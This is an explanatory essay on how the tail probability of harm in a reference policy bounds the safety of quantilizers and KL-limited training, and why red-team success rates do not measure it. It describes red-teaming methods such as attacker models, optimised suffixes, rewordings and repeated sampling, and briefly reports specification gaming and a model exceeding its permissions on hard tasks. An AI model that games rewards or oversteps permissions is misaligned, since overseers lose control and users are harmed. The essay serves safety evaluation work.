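# What red-teaming results show about how often a reference policy causes harm

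## The reference policy and how rare its harms must be

A reference policy is a fixed rule for choosing actions. Developers assume it is mostly safe and allow another AI system to depart from it only to a limited degree. Researchers also call it the base policy or the base distribution. In reinforcement learning, a policy assigns a probability to each possible action in each situation. For a language model, the situation is the input text and the action is the output text, so the model is a policy. A typical reference policy is a language model trained to predict human writing, with no further training toward a goal.

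Developers keep systems near a reference policy because the scores they train on are imperfect. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a system trained on the boat-racing game Coastrunners that raised its score by circling past a single boost and never finished the race. Staying close to ordinary behaviour leaves less room for such tricks. The common method, described in *Lecture 10* of Lambert's course on language model training, is to maximise reward minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model. A quantilizer is a stricter design. It picks at random from the top fraction q of the reference policy's actions, ranked by a proxy score, which is the designers' imperfect measure of success. The idea comes from Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents it as a compromise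 between copying a human and maximising a goal.

Both methods inherit the reference policy's faults. If the reference policy occasionally does something harmful and that action scores well, the new system will do it more often. The size of the increase depends on the method and determines how rare the harm must be in the reference policy.

### Red-teaming

Most evidence about harmful behaviour comes from red-teaming, a deliberate search for inputs that make a system misbehave. Experts can do this by hand, writing prompts, reading the answers and trying again. Ozcam, Onen and Tatli (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, find this too slow, so they have an attacker model write the prompts. This is a second language model that they train against the model under test. Other teams instruct an existing model to write the attacks. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting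 Rare Language Model Behaviors*, had a helpful-only version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 100,000 queries about each dangerous substance on a list.

Red teams also use optimisation, in which a program changes an input piece by piece and keeps whatever raises a score. In *AutoRISE*, Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri (2026) let a coding agent rewrite the whole attack strategy after each round of scoring, which raised the average success rate on held-out models by 17 percentage points over the best earlier method. Optimisation can also find text that ordinary use would never produce. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) borrowed a technique of this type to look for text that a reward model scores highly, and the best text they found had a probability of roughly e^−1340 under the language model Llama 2-chat.

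How much a red-teaming search finds depends partly on who or what is searching. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that an automated search made 3.9 times as many discoveries as human experts did with the same number of queries to the same model. A quantilizer's designer needs a measure that depends only on the reference policy.

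### The tail probability of harm

That property is the tail probability of harm, p: the probability that the reference policy, given an ordinary input, produces an output in a defined harmful class. Chance enters twice. An input x arrives from the ordinary distribution D, the mix of inputs for which the figure is to hold, and then the policy draws one output from the many it could give. Write e(x) for the probability that the output for input x is harmful. Then

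p = the average of e(x) over inputs x drawn from D.

Jones and colleagues call e(x) the elicitation probability. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, call the same quantity query risk, and their measurements show why sampling one output per input is a poor way to estimate it. They gave five safety-trained models 313 harmful requests with no jailbreak (a trick for getting around safety training). Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it produced its single most likely output. When the researchers drew 10,000 random outputs per request, 74.0% of the requests led to at least one harmful answer, and for many of these e(x) was small but not zero.

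The input matters just as much. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each request 25 times without adversarial intent. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated probability of harm rose from 5 × 10^−12 with the original wording to 1.5 × 10^−3 with the worst rewording, a factor of 300 million. All of the requests were for harmful help, so they don't represent ordinary use, and none of these figures is a value of p.

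Because p is an average, quite different policies can have the same p. If every input has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, then p is 10^−8. It is also 10^−8 if one input in a million leads to harm one time in a hundred and the rest are safe. A red team might never see the first policy cause harm, but it could confirm the second policy's fault in an afternoon once it had found the right input.

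The figure also has no meaning until someone defines harm. The judge, the person or program that labels outputs, decides this. Angell and colleagues used a judge model that grades outputs from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted 0.75 and above as harmful. A different cut-off would have given a different p for the same model.

### What a quantilizer guarantees

Fix an input x, and write π(a|x) for the probability that the reference policy takes action a. Rank the actions by proxy score and go down the list from the top until the actions passed have a total probability of q under the reference policy. The quantilizer chooses among these, in proportion to their reference probabilities. Since those add up to q, dividing by q makes them add up to one:

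Q(a|x) = π(a|x) / q for actions in the top fraction, and Q(a|x) = 0 for all others.

One detail needs care. The running total may jump past q at the last action on the list. That action then receives only the share of probability still left over, which is at most π(a|x)/q. So for every action

Q(a|x) ≤ π(a|x) / q,

and a quantilizer takes no action more than 1/q times as often as the reference policy does. Now add up both sides over the harmful actions. The left side becomes the quantilizer's probability of harm on input x, and the right side becomes e(x)/q. Averaging over inputs from D gives the guarantee: **the quantilizer's probability of harm is at most p/q.**

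The proof works for any proxy score, however bad. The bound holds with equality when every harmful action ranks inside the top fraction. This is the situation that worries people about proxy scores, so a careful designer should plan for the full factor of 1/q.

If q = 0.01 and the designer will tolerate one harmful action in a million, then p/0.01 must be at most 10^−6, so p must be at most 10^−8. That is one harmful output in a hundred million ordinary ones, and checking for a rate that low by plain sampling would take a great many samples. A tolerance of one in a million isn't especially strict. Angell and colleagues point out that a model answering a million queries a day at that rate would produce one harmful output a day on average. With a more lenient q of 0.1, p could be as high as 10^−7, but the quantilizer would gain less from the proxy score.

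Best-of-n sampling, the simplest practical relative of a quantilizer, has the same kind of upper bound on harm. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, an essay on building quantilizers from language models, describes drawing n outputs from the model and returning the one with the best score. A harmful output can be returned only if it is among the n draws. If each draw has probability p of being harmful, the chance of that is at most np. Best-of-100 can therefore raise the probability of harm by up to a factor of 100, the same as a quantilizer with q = 0.01.

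Taylor's original guarantee concerns expected cost, and Carey shows that it fails if an action's unmeasured effects can be arbitrarily good as well as arbitrarily bad. Counting harm as a yes-or-no event avoids this problem because the count can't be negative, but it treats a rude reply and a catastrophe as equal if the harmful class includes both. Carey also notes that the guarantee covers the exact quantilizer, while his experiments used neural networks trained to approximate one from a limited set of demonstrations.

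Repetition is a bigger difficulty. MIRI reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. Ten choices in a row, each with q = 0.01, can make a particular sequence of actions up to 100^10, or 10^20, times as likely as it was under the reference policy. The quantilizer's first choice also partly determines the next input, which is therefore no longer a draw from D. The bound of p/q per action holds only if D already includes the situations that the quantilizer brings about, or if a whole plan counts as one action.

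### What a limit on KL divergence guarantees

Most developers use a penalty or limit on Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence instead. For a new policy ρ and the reference policy π, the definition that Kwa and colleagues give is

KL(ρ‖π) = Σ ρ(a) ln( ρ(a) / π(a) ).

KL divergence is the average, over the new policy's actions, of the logarithm of the ratio between how often the new policy takes an action and how often the reference policy does. It is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. A quantilizer caps this ratio for every action, whereas a KL limit caps only the average of its logarithm, which grows very slowly as the ratio rises.

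Let h be the new policy's probability of harm. To find how much harm a limit of K nats allows, we treat the input and the action as one random pair, with the input drawn from D for both policies.

1. Sort all pairs into two bins, harmful and harmless. Merging outcomes can never increase KL divergence, so K ≥ h ln(h/p) + (1−h) ln((1−h)/(1−p)).
2. Separate the terms: K ≥ h ln(1/p) + (1−h) ln(1/(1−p)) − S, where S = −h ln h − (1−h) ln(1−h) is the entropy of a coin that lands on "harm" with probability h.
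3. The middle term is never negative, and the entropy of a coin is never more than ln 2. Dropping the one and replacing the other gives h ln(1/p) ≤ K + ln 2.

Hence

h ≤ (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p).

Sethuraman's *Notes on Hydrodynamic Limits and Related Topics* (2026) states a slightly sharper version, with ln(1 + 1/p) in the denominator, as a standard tool for studying systems of many particles. For small p, the two versions agree to many decimal places.

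With K = 10 and p = 10^−9, the bound is (10 + 0.69)/20.72, or about 0.52. So even if the reference policy does harm only once in a billion outputs, the new policy could do harm more than half the time. The bound is nearly tight, because a policy that chooses a harmful output with probability 0.516, and otherwise behaves like the reference policy, has a KL divergence of almost exactly 10 nats.

| Tail probability p | Most harm allowed with a quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Most harm allowed with a KL limit of 10 nats |
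|---|---|---|
| 10^−4 | 0.01 | no limit |
| 10^−6 | 0.0001 | 0.77 |
| 10^−8 | 0.000001 | 0.58 |
| 10^−9 | 0.0000001 | 0.52 |
| 10^−12 | 0.0000000001 | 0.39 |

Making the reference policy a thousand times safer makes the quantilizer a thousand times safer too, but it lowers the ceiling on the probability of harm under the KL limit only from 0.52 to 0.39. For a 10-nat limit to guarantee at most one harmful action in a million, the reference policy's probability of harm, p, would have to be less than 10^-4,000,000.

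*Sensitivity Analysis for Rare Events based on Rényi Divergence* (2018) makes precise why the top row reads "no limit". If the reference policy's outputs are harmful with probability p, keeping only those outputs gives a policy that always causes harm, and its KL divergence from the reference policy is exactly ln(1/p). At p = 10^−4, the divergence is 9.2 nats, which is within a budget of 10.

A divergence of ten nats is realistic. In one experiment in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), a language model trained with a KL penalty ended at a divergence of 11.6 nats, and one trained without the penalty ended at 114.0. A divergence of 114 nats limits how often the trained model causes harm only if p, the reference policy's probability of harm, is below about 10^−50.

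A single policy can satisfy both kinds of limit, and the limit on the ratio then gives a much tighter bound on harm. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) gives the KL divergence of best-of-n sampling as at most ln n − (n−1)/n, which is 3.6 nats for n = 100. If p is 10^−8, that figure alone implies only that the probability of harm is below 0.23. But best-of-100 sampling multiplies the probability of any outcome by at most 100, so the probability of harm is in fact at most 10^−6.

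These ceilings describe what a KL limit permits. Training reaches them only if harmful outputs earn higher reward, and often they won't. Kwa and colleagues proved that when errors in the reward are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are not very rare, a policy can earn arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence from the reference model while being no more useful than it. The reward models they tested looked light-tailed, which is reassuring about those models. But a developer can't get that reassurance from the KL limit alone, because it depends on the reward.

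### Why safe demonstrators don't make p zero

We need to measure p because it isn't zero, even if the reference policy learned from people who would never do the harmful thing. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain why in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*.

Part of the explanation is that imitation training minimises KL(demonstrators‖model), which penalises a model heavily for giving too little probability to things people do but hardly at all for giving a little to things they never do. If the demonstrators never take some action and the model gives it probability p, the model's extra loss is −ln(1−p), which is approximately p when p is small. A probability of 10^−6 therefore adds only one millionth of a nat per action. That loss is far too small to detect in a training run, but the probability is a hundred times too large for the quantilizer in the example above. Cohen and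 colleagues prove more generally that an optimised policy and the demonstrators can both be arbitrarily close to the imitator while the divergence of the optimised policy from the demonstrators is infinite.

Cohen and colleagues analyse how an ideal Bayesian imitator would handle new situations. The imitator considers every computable hypothesis about how the demonstrators behave and gives shorter programs more weight. For any hypothesis that fits the data, there is a second one that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, and from then on predicts that the demonstrators will pursue the highest reward by any means. The second program is longer only by the code needed to describe the event and the goal. If that takes 30 extra bits, the second hypothesis starts with at least 2^−30, or about one billionth, of the first's weight. No data from before the event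 can lower that share, because the two hypotheses make identical predictions until then. More training data helps very little. It uses up simple novel events, but the complexity of the simplest one still to come grows extremely slowly.

No real language model is an ideal Bayesian, so Cohen and colleagues looked for the effect in Mixtral-8x7B, a language model without goal-directed training. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation, rewarded it for positive sentiment in the student's replies, and held it within 10 or 20 nats of Mixtral, the reference policy, over the whole episode. The agent drifted toward saying nothing. An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns half the maximum reward, and once the teacher has gone silent, staying silent adds little to the agent's divergence from Mixtral. Because e^10 is about 22,000, a 10-nat limit allows behaviour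 that occurs in about one in 22,000 conversations under the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 of the human conversations in the training data had a teacher who kept answering with silence. If they are right, Mixtral produces this behaviour more often than the people it learned from.

The evidence is suggestive rather than conclusive because the frequency of silent teachers in the data is a guess, the harm was trivial, and Cohen and colleagues say that systems at the time were too weak to show the full failure. They also describe a theoretical remedy, an imitator that gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible hypothesis assigns to it and gives the remaining probability to asking a human for help. Nobody had a practical way to build one when they wrote.

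Prompting can also make the reference policy behave differently from the demonstrators. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* considers a reference policy made by asking a language model to write as a good person would. Such a prompt will sometimes produce text from a person who only believes they are good, and selecting hard for capability makes it more likely that the text's author isn't a plausible human at all. Evaluators therefore have to estimate p on the trained model itself, not infer it from the demonstrators' good conduct. They also have to use the prompt and sampling settings the model will have in use, because changing either one creates a different reference policy with a different p.

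## Why a red-team success rate is not the policy's probability of harm

Red teams usually report a success rate, which is the share of attacks, or of attack goals, on which the judge found harm. The success rate and p are averages of the same elicitation probabilities over different inputs. It is therefore wrong to read a 60% success rate as a rough estimate of p, or as a ceiling on it, even though ordinary users presumably cause less trouble than people who are trying to.

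### One quantity, two averages

Call the distribution of inputs that a red team's procedure produces the attack distribution, R. Suppose the team draws one output for each attack, and write s for the success rate it would reach with unlimited attacks. Just as p is the average of e(x) over D,

s = the average of e(x) over inputs x drawn from R.

To connect the two, split the ordinary inputs into those that look like the red team's attacks and all the rest. Let f be the share that look like attacks, and assume that this share has the same mix of attacks as R. Let u be the average elicitation probability of the rest. Then

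p = f·s + (1 − f)·u.

The red team measures s and learns nothing about f or u. Neither s nor p bounds the other, since p is 0 even when every attack succeeds (s is 1) if no ordinary input resembles an attack and the other inputs are safe. It is also possible for every attack to fail (s is 0) while p is close to 1, because all the other inputs lead to harm.

Some plausible figures show what this means in practice. Say that 1 in 10 million ordinary inputs is attack-like, that attacks succeed 60% of the time, and that all other inputs cause harm once in a million. Then

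p = 10^−7 × 0.6 + (1 − 10^−7) × 10^−6 ≈ 1.06 × 10^−6.

About 94% of p comes from inputs that don't resemble the attacks. If the developer retrains the model until every attack fails, the success rate drops from 60% to zero, but p drops only from 1.06 × 10^−6 to 1.00 × 10^−6, so a quantilizer built on the model would be about 6% safer. The attacks still matter to a designer who needs a much lower p. The quantilizer in the earlier example needed p to be at most 10^−8, and the attack-like inputs alone contribute 6 × 10^−8.

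A red-team success rate can also understate a policy's probability of harm. A policy might refuse every request on the red team's list, so that s = 0, but delete files the user needed in 1 of every 500 long office tasks. If such tasks make up 1 in 1,000 ordinary inputs, its p is at least 2 × 10^−6, nearly double that of the policy on which 60% of attacks succeeded.

OpenAI's results for its model GPT-6 Astra partly fit this pattern. OpenAI tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what it has permission to do. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which Astra still drew about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol did. The comparison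 is only a rough one because the flags cover more kinds of behaviour than the test does, but nobody could have worked out the simulation result from the test result.

### The same behaviour, measured both ways

A cleaner comparison needs both rates for the same model and behaviour. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, gives both for nine kinds of disallowed content from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The first rate comes from a test set of "challenging prompts", which are real user conversations that led earlier models to misbehave. The second comes from roughly 700,000 ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.4 in March 2026. Automated graders produced the labels. The last column divides the first rate by the second.

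| Category | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures per 100,000 ordinary turns | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 276 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 182 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 351 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |
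| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0 |

The ratio between the two columns varies by a factor of 20 among the seven categories with any failures on the test set, so no single multiplier converts one column into the other. The categories also rank differently. Sexual content is the most common failure in ordinary use but comes third on the test set, well behind violence, which is one-eighth as common as sexual content in ordinary use. In the last two rows, the model passed the whole test but still failed in ordinary use, as in the invented case of the office tasks.

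The success rate has also been a poor guide to whether a new model is better or worse than the last one. Across three successive model releases, Williams and colleagues found 13 cases in which the rate of a category of failure in ordinary use changed by a factor of 1.5 or more. Results on the challenging prompts predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them, about as often as chance would. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for example, failures on sexual content fell from 6.6% to 3.9% on the challenging prompts but rose from 53.0 to 88.7 per 100,000 turns in ordinary use.

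Williams and colleagues also tried to calibrate the test. For each category, they fitted a line relating test scores to ordinary rates on three earlier models, then used it to predict the ordinary rate for GPT-5.4. The prediction was within a factor of about two in seven of the nine categories. But assuming that the ordinary rate had not changed since GPT-5.2 gave a closer estimate in five of the nine, so most of the accuracy probably came from the earlier ordinary rates and little from the test scores. The calibration failed worst for non-violent wrongdoing, where the test score was zero. It predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 turns, and the real figure was 11.4.

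These numbers are limited evidence about red-teaming. The challenging prompts are old failures collected from users, while a red team writes new attacks, for which the gap could be larger or smaller. The ordinary conversations leave out business customers, programmers using the model through its interface, and anyone who hadn't agreed to share data. They also include any attacks real users attempted, as D should if those users are part of the intended use.

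The next model, GPT-5.5, shows a similar gap. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that the model fails 17.8% of the challenging prompts on harassment and an estimated 0.056% of ordinary conversation turns. The first rate is a little over 300 times the second. OpenAI warns in the card that error rates on the challenging prompts don't represent average traffic.

All of these behaviours are common compared with the harms that matter to a quantilizer's designer. OpenAI made its pre-release estimates by replaying past conversations with the new model. *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that this method can't measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages. The designer in the earlier example has to know about harms 500 times rarer than that.

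### Counting the best of many tries

So far, s has been the chance that a single output is harmful. Many published success rates measure something else, and the difference can be enormous. If a red team draws K outputs for each attack and records a success when at least one is harmful, it estimates

the average of 1 − (1 − e(x))^K over inputs x drawn from R.

With K = 100, an attack that works on 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, because 1 − 0.99^100 is about 0.63. The model and p are the same as with K = 1.

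Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give a framework for spotting such differences. They treat a success rate as an estimate of an underlying probability. That probability has no definite value until the red team specifies what counts as success, which distribution its attack goals come from, under what conditions it attacks, and how it combines several tries into one verdict. Two success rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and each rate measures its own probability accurately. The same conditions apply to comparing a success rate with p.

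Chouldechova and colleagues' main example is a published comparison of two attacks on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. One attack, which appends a string of optimised text to the request, had a success rate of 0.31. The other, which varies only the model's sampling settings, had a success rate of 0.89. For the first attack, the original researchers drew one output per request. For the second, they drew 392, eight from each of 49 settings, and a scoring program picked the most harmful-looking one for the judge. With that many tries, a request that yields harm 1% of the time succeeds 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues liken the comparison to a drug trial that compares survival after two years on one treatment with survival after three years on another.

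Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how far repeated tries alone could raise the success rate. An earlier benchmark had reported that Llama 2 7B Chat answered 31% of 160 supposedly harmful requests harmfully when asked once, with no attack. They sent the same plain requests to the same model 50 times each at a very random sampling setting, and 83% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. The best of the benchmark's 17 attack methods had scored 88%, also after about 50 tries. The two teams used different judges, so the small difference between 83% and 88% means little. The rise from 31% to 83% required no attack, though some of it may be due to the more random setting rather than the repeated tries.

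Best-of-many counting is the right measure when someone wants dangerous instructions, because they can ask a hundred times and need only one answer. In its tests with attackers that adapt over a conversation, OpenAI reports how often Astra withstands every attempt, as a function of the number of attempts the attacker gets. The curve shows how much of the result comes from persistence. Readers can't convert a single figure reported without K into an average of e(x), let alone into p.

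### Temperature, goals and judges

Sampling temperature, which controls how random each word choice is, affects the two kinds of count differently. Chouldechova and colleagues gave Llama 2 13B Chat 100 harmful requests and drew 49 outputs per request under each of the 49 settings. The share of single outputs that were harmful stayed near 0.2 under almost every setting and changed only at the highest temperatures, while the best-of-49 rate rose steadily with temperature.

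The explanation is how e(x) varies between requests. Suppose one request in five always leads to harm and the others never do. The average of e(x) is 0.2, and the best-of-49 rate is also 0.2, because further tries on a safe request still produce no harm. If instead every request leads to harm one time in five, the average is still 0.2, but the best-of-49 rate is above 0.9999. Raising the temperature moved Llama 2 from something like the first case toward the second. Many requests became less likely to produce harm, while many others went from almost no chance of producing it to a small one. The smaller 7B model fit this pattern less well, and its single-output rate rose more clearly with temperature.

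Because p is an average, it does not change when the same total risk is spread over more inputs. But a red team that samples the model at a temperature of 2.0 is testing a different reference policy from the one a developer will run at 1.0. Its success rate may be accurate for the policy at 2.0, which nobody intends to use.

The choice of requests matters at least as much. Some of the 160 requests in the benchmark weren't harmful by any reasonable standard, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests on political activities with OpenAI's usage policy at the time. A helpful answer would have clearly broken the policy in one case, arguably in seven, and not at all in two. Yet the benchmark's paper had reported success rates above 80% in this category as evidence of a weakness in the models.

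Difficulty also varies between topics. If a team happens to write easy requests about adult content and hard ones about crime, the model will look weaker on adult content whatever its real tendencies. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that drawing the harmful requests from actual use would solve this problem, because the rates would then describe how often the model complies with requests people make. Such a rate is closer to p, but it still omits how often those requests arrive, which is f in the formula above, and the harm that follows from requests no one would list as harmful.

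An attack set's success rate also depends on which models the attacks were written to defeat. OpenAI tested Astra on a fixed set of prompts that attacker models had produced to defeat earlier GPT models. Two of those earlier models, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused less often than Astra did. OpenAI says this is expected because the prompts were designed to beat them, and that the scores don't represent how those models perform in real traffic. Part of the gap between the older models and Astra therefore comes from how the prompts were selected.

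Finally, the judge can raise or lower a success rate while the outputs stay the same. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a jailbreak that succeeded 24% of the time against Claude Haiku and 40% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a judge that follows fixed rules. With ChatGPT as the judge, the figures were 64% and 36%, which made Haiku look like the more vulnerable model. Similarly, GPT-5.5 seemed to fail 13.2% of the challenging prompts on hate, but OpenAI traced the score to requests to translate hateful text, and its policies allow such translations. A judge's errors also distort estimates of p, especially when harm is rare. But if the red team and the people estimating p use different judges, their figures refer to different classes of harmful outputs.

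### How much one request can hide

A typical test samples one output for one wording of each request. Angell and colleagues found a gap between the most likely output and 10,000 random ones in all five models they tested, including Llama-3.1-8B.

| Model | Requests whose most likely output was harmful | Requests with at least one harmful output in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
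| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

For Olmo-3-7B, the most likely output was harmful for 1 of 313 requests, and at least one of 10,000 samples was harmful for 56. Neither column gives the average of e(x) over the requests. The left column can miss a request that leads to harm 40% of the time, if the most likely output is a refusal. The right column is a best-of-many count with K = 10,000. A request with an elicitation probability of only 10^−4 has a 63% chance of being counted, and it then counts as much as a request that leads to harm half the time. The comparison between models also depends on the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tie on the most likely output, but Llama's rate is ten percentage points higher after 10,000 samples.

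Wording has an even larger effect. Angell and colleagues estimated e(x) for each of their 25 rewordings of a request by sampling from an altered copy of the model under test and correcting for the alteration. For one request about xenophobia, the estimate for Phi-4 rose from 9.3 × 10^−7 with the original wording to 0.19 with the worst rewording. The estimate rose from 1.3 × 10^−7 to 0.28 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.0 × 10^−4 to 0.45 for Qwen2.5-7B.

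Picking the worst of 25 rewordings is another best-of-many count, but here the worst wording also raises the average across wordings. If users chose among the 26 wordings of the xenophobia request equally often, the worst one alone would bring Phi-4's average for that request to at least 0.19/26, or about 0.007, which is nearly 8,000 times the estimate for the original wording. A test set with one wording per request can therefore greatly underestimate the average for a request, or greatly overestimate it if it happens to use the worst wording.

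Direct sampling supports the high end of these estimates. Angell and colleagues took 100 of the requests and drew 100 ordinary outputs for each. Phi-4 produced at least one harmful output for 5% of the requests with the original wording and 31% with the worst rewording. The share rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Drawing 200 outputs for each of the worst rewordings also gave rates in line with the estimates.

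Nobody checked the lowest estimates by direct sampling. The longest direct runs had 10,000 outputs per request, so the smallest nonzero rate they could measure was 10^−4, and Angell and colleagues left requests with no harmful outputs out of the comparison. Values such as 1.3 × 10^−7, or the 5 × 10^−12 behind the 300-million-fold shift for another request to Phi-4, therefore depend entirely on the altered-copy method. At a rate of 5 × 10^−12, it would take about 200 billion samples on average to see one harmful output.

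Wording has a large effect even if those values are wrong. The tiny estimate implies that Phi-4 gave no harmful output in 10,000 tries at the original xenophobia request. If so, its true rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, and 0.19 is still more than 600 times as high.

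## What a discovered failure proves and what a failed search proves

When a red team finds an input that leads to harm, it shows that p is above zero. The designer already knew this if the policy is a language model that samples from its whole vocabulary, because such a model gives every possible text some probability. The designer needs to know how far above zero p is, and a single failure often reveals little about that.

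A discovered failure proves that p is above zero only if D contains the input and the policy can produce the output under its ordinary settings. In some attacks, the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer, which ordinary users may be unable to do. Many developers also restrict the model to the k most likely tokens (words or pieces of words) at each step, which gives some outputs a probability of exactly zero.

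A reported failure is also proof only if the judge that flagged it was right. *Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated red team that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the harmful phrase. The paper estimates that common pattern-matching judges flag about 90% of real successes and 30% of harmless replies. If 1 attempt in 100 really succeeds, only 3% of such a judge's flags are real, and if 1 in 1,000 does, only 0.3% are. A person therefore has to reread a reported failure before it counts as proof.

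### Adding up the failures found

A language model writes one token at a time, so the probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Anyone with access to those probabilities can compute it, whatever trick produced the output. Each distinct failure accounts for a separate slice of p, and adding the slices gives a lower bound:

p ≥ the sum of D(x) · π(y|x) over all distinct harmful pairs of input x and output y found.

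Usually nobody knows D(x), the probability that an ordinary user sends exactly this input. Researchers can still get a lower bound on the input's elicitation probability e(x) by summing π(y|x) over the harmful outputs they have found.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, built a program that searches for harmful outputs. The possible answers to a prompt form a tree that branches at every token. The program follows the branches that look both probable and harmful, guided by a pattern in the model's internal activations that separates harmful answers from harmless ones. The program's lower bound on the probability of harm remains valid even if this guidance is wrong, because missing harmful answers only makes the bound lower.

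For one request about an explosive's ingredients, the program proved that Llama-3.2-3B has at least a 4 × 10^−7 probability of answering harmfully. Plain sampling with the same budget of 1,000 tokens found no harm and gave an upper limit of 0.05. For a similar request to Phi-4, the lower bound was 2 × 10^−14 and the upper limit was 0.26. The upper limits are high because 1,000 tokens allowed only about 69 plain answers from Llama and 12 from Phi-4. More samples would have lowered them, but with gaps of five orders of magnitude for Llama and thirteen for Phi-4, the actual probabilities remain very uncertain.

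These figures are all for one prompt at a temperature of 1.0. At 0.2, the lower bound for Llama was 4 × 10^−19, though part of the drop may be due to a less successful search. The higher bound, at 1.0, would put Llama over the earlier quantilizer's limit of 10^−8 only if this exact request made up more than about 2% of ordinary inputs.

### Why the sum is usually far too low

Figures in *Output Scouting* (Bell and Fonseca, 2024) show how far the summed probabilities of discovered failures can fall below e(x). Bell and Fonseca asked Llama-3-8B 1,000 times whether it was all right to ignore a court summons, and 6 of the answers wrongly said yes, so plain sampling puts e(x) at about 0.006. The tokens in those six answers had a typical probability of 0.50, and answers could run to 30 tokens. A 30-token answer with that probability per token has a probability of 0.50^30, or about 10^−9. Six such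 answers add up to about 6 × 10^−9, a million times below the sampling estimate.

The missing probability belongs to answers that say the same thing in other words. About six million texts, each as likely as one of the six, would add up to the observed 0.006. The problem grows quickly with length. A 300-token text with the same typical probability per token has a probability of about 5 × 10^−91, and the record of an AI agent's work can run to many thousands of tokens.

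Finding more failures may barely raise their total probability. Bell and Fonseca's method samples tokens at a different temperature and records how likely each one would have been at the normal temperature. It found 28 harmful answers to the summons question in 1,000 tries, but their average probability per token was 0.063. A 30-token text at that average has a probability of about 10^−36. The search had shifted toward strange wordings that the model almost never uses at the normal temperature.

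Nazeri and colleagues reduce the problem by stopping as soon as the judge flags the opening of an answer. The opening's probability then covers every possible continuation. This worked in their explosives tests because the judge flagged any answer that contained one of three listed terms, and continuing an answer can't remove a term. Stopping early would help much less with a program whose only harmful line is the four-hundredth. It would also mislead if an answer that looked harmful at first went on to explain why nobody should do what it described.

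### What clean samples prove

Plain sampling gives an upper limit on p. If the policy produces harm with probability p, the chance that n independent samples contain no harm is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance has dropped to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 10,000 clean samples the limit is 3 × 10^−4. To bring it down to 10^−8, a developer needs 300 million clean samples. If one of them turns out to be harmful, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, or 1.6 × 10^−8, and the developer has to extend the run to about 470 million samples, with no more harmful outputs, to reach 10^−8.

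The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct limit. If p is above 3/n, fewer than one in twenty sets of n trials will contain no failures. The probability that p is below the limit also depends on what the developer had reason to believe beforehand, so it need not be 95%.

The samples must be independent, but test prompts often aren't. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works at the research arm of the security firm APIsec, points out that teams write many prompts from a few templates, so related prompts tend to pass or fail together. By the standard correction, 520 prompts in groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, carry about as much information as 274 independent prompts. The upper limit on the failure rate after a run with no failures then rises from 0.6% to roughly 1.1%.

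Drawing several answers to the same prompt causes a similar problem. In Kaur's example, Anthropic reported 4 flagged prompts out of 328 for its model Claude 2. It had drawn five answers to each prompt but did not say how many of the 1,640 answers were harmful, so a reader can't calculate the harm rate per answer.

### A certified limit for attackers' conversations

The same arithmetic works for any distribution we can sample from, but the result applies only to that distribution. *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?* (Wang, Chaudhary et al., 2025) uses it to certify how often a model gives dangerous help in a conversation with an attacker. The paper's method, C3LLM, starts from a harmful goal and 100 milder questions related to it, written by other language models. Each conversation is a random sequence of these questions.

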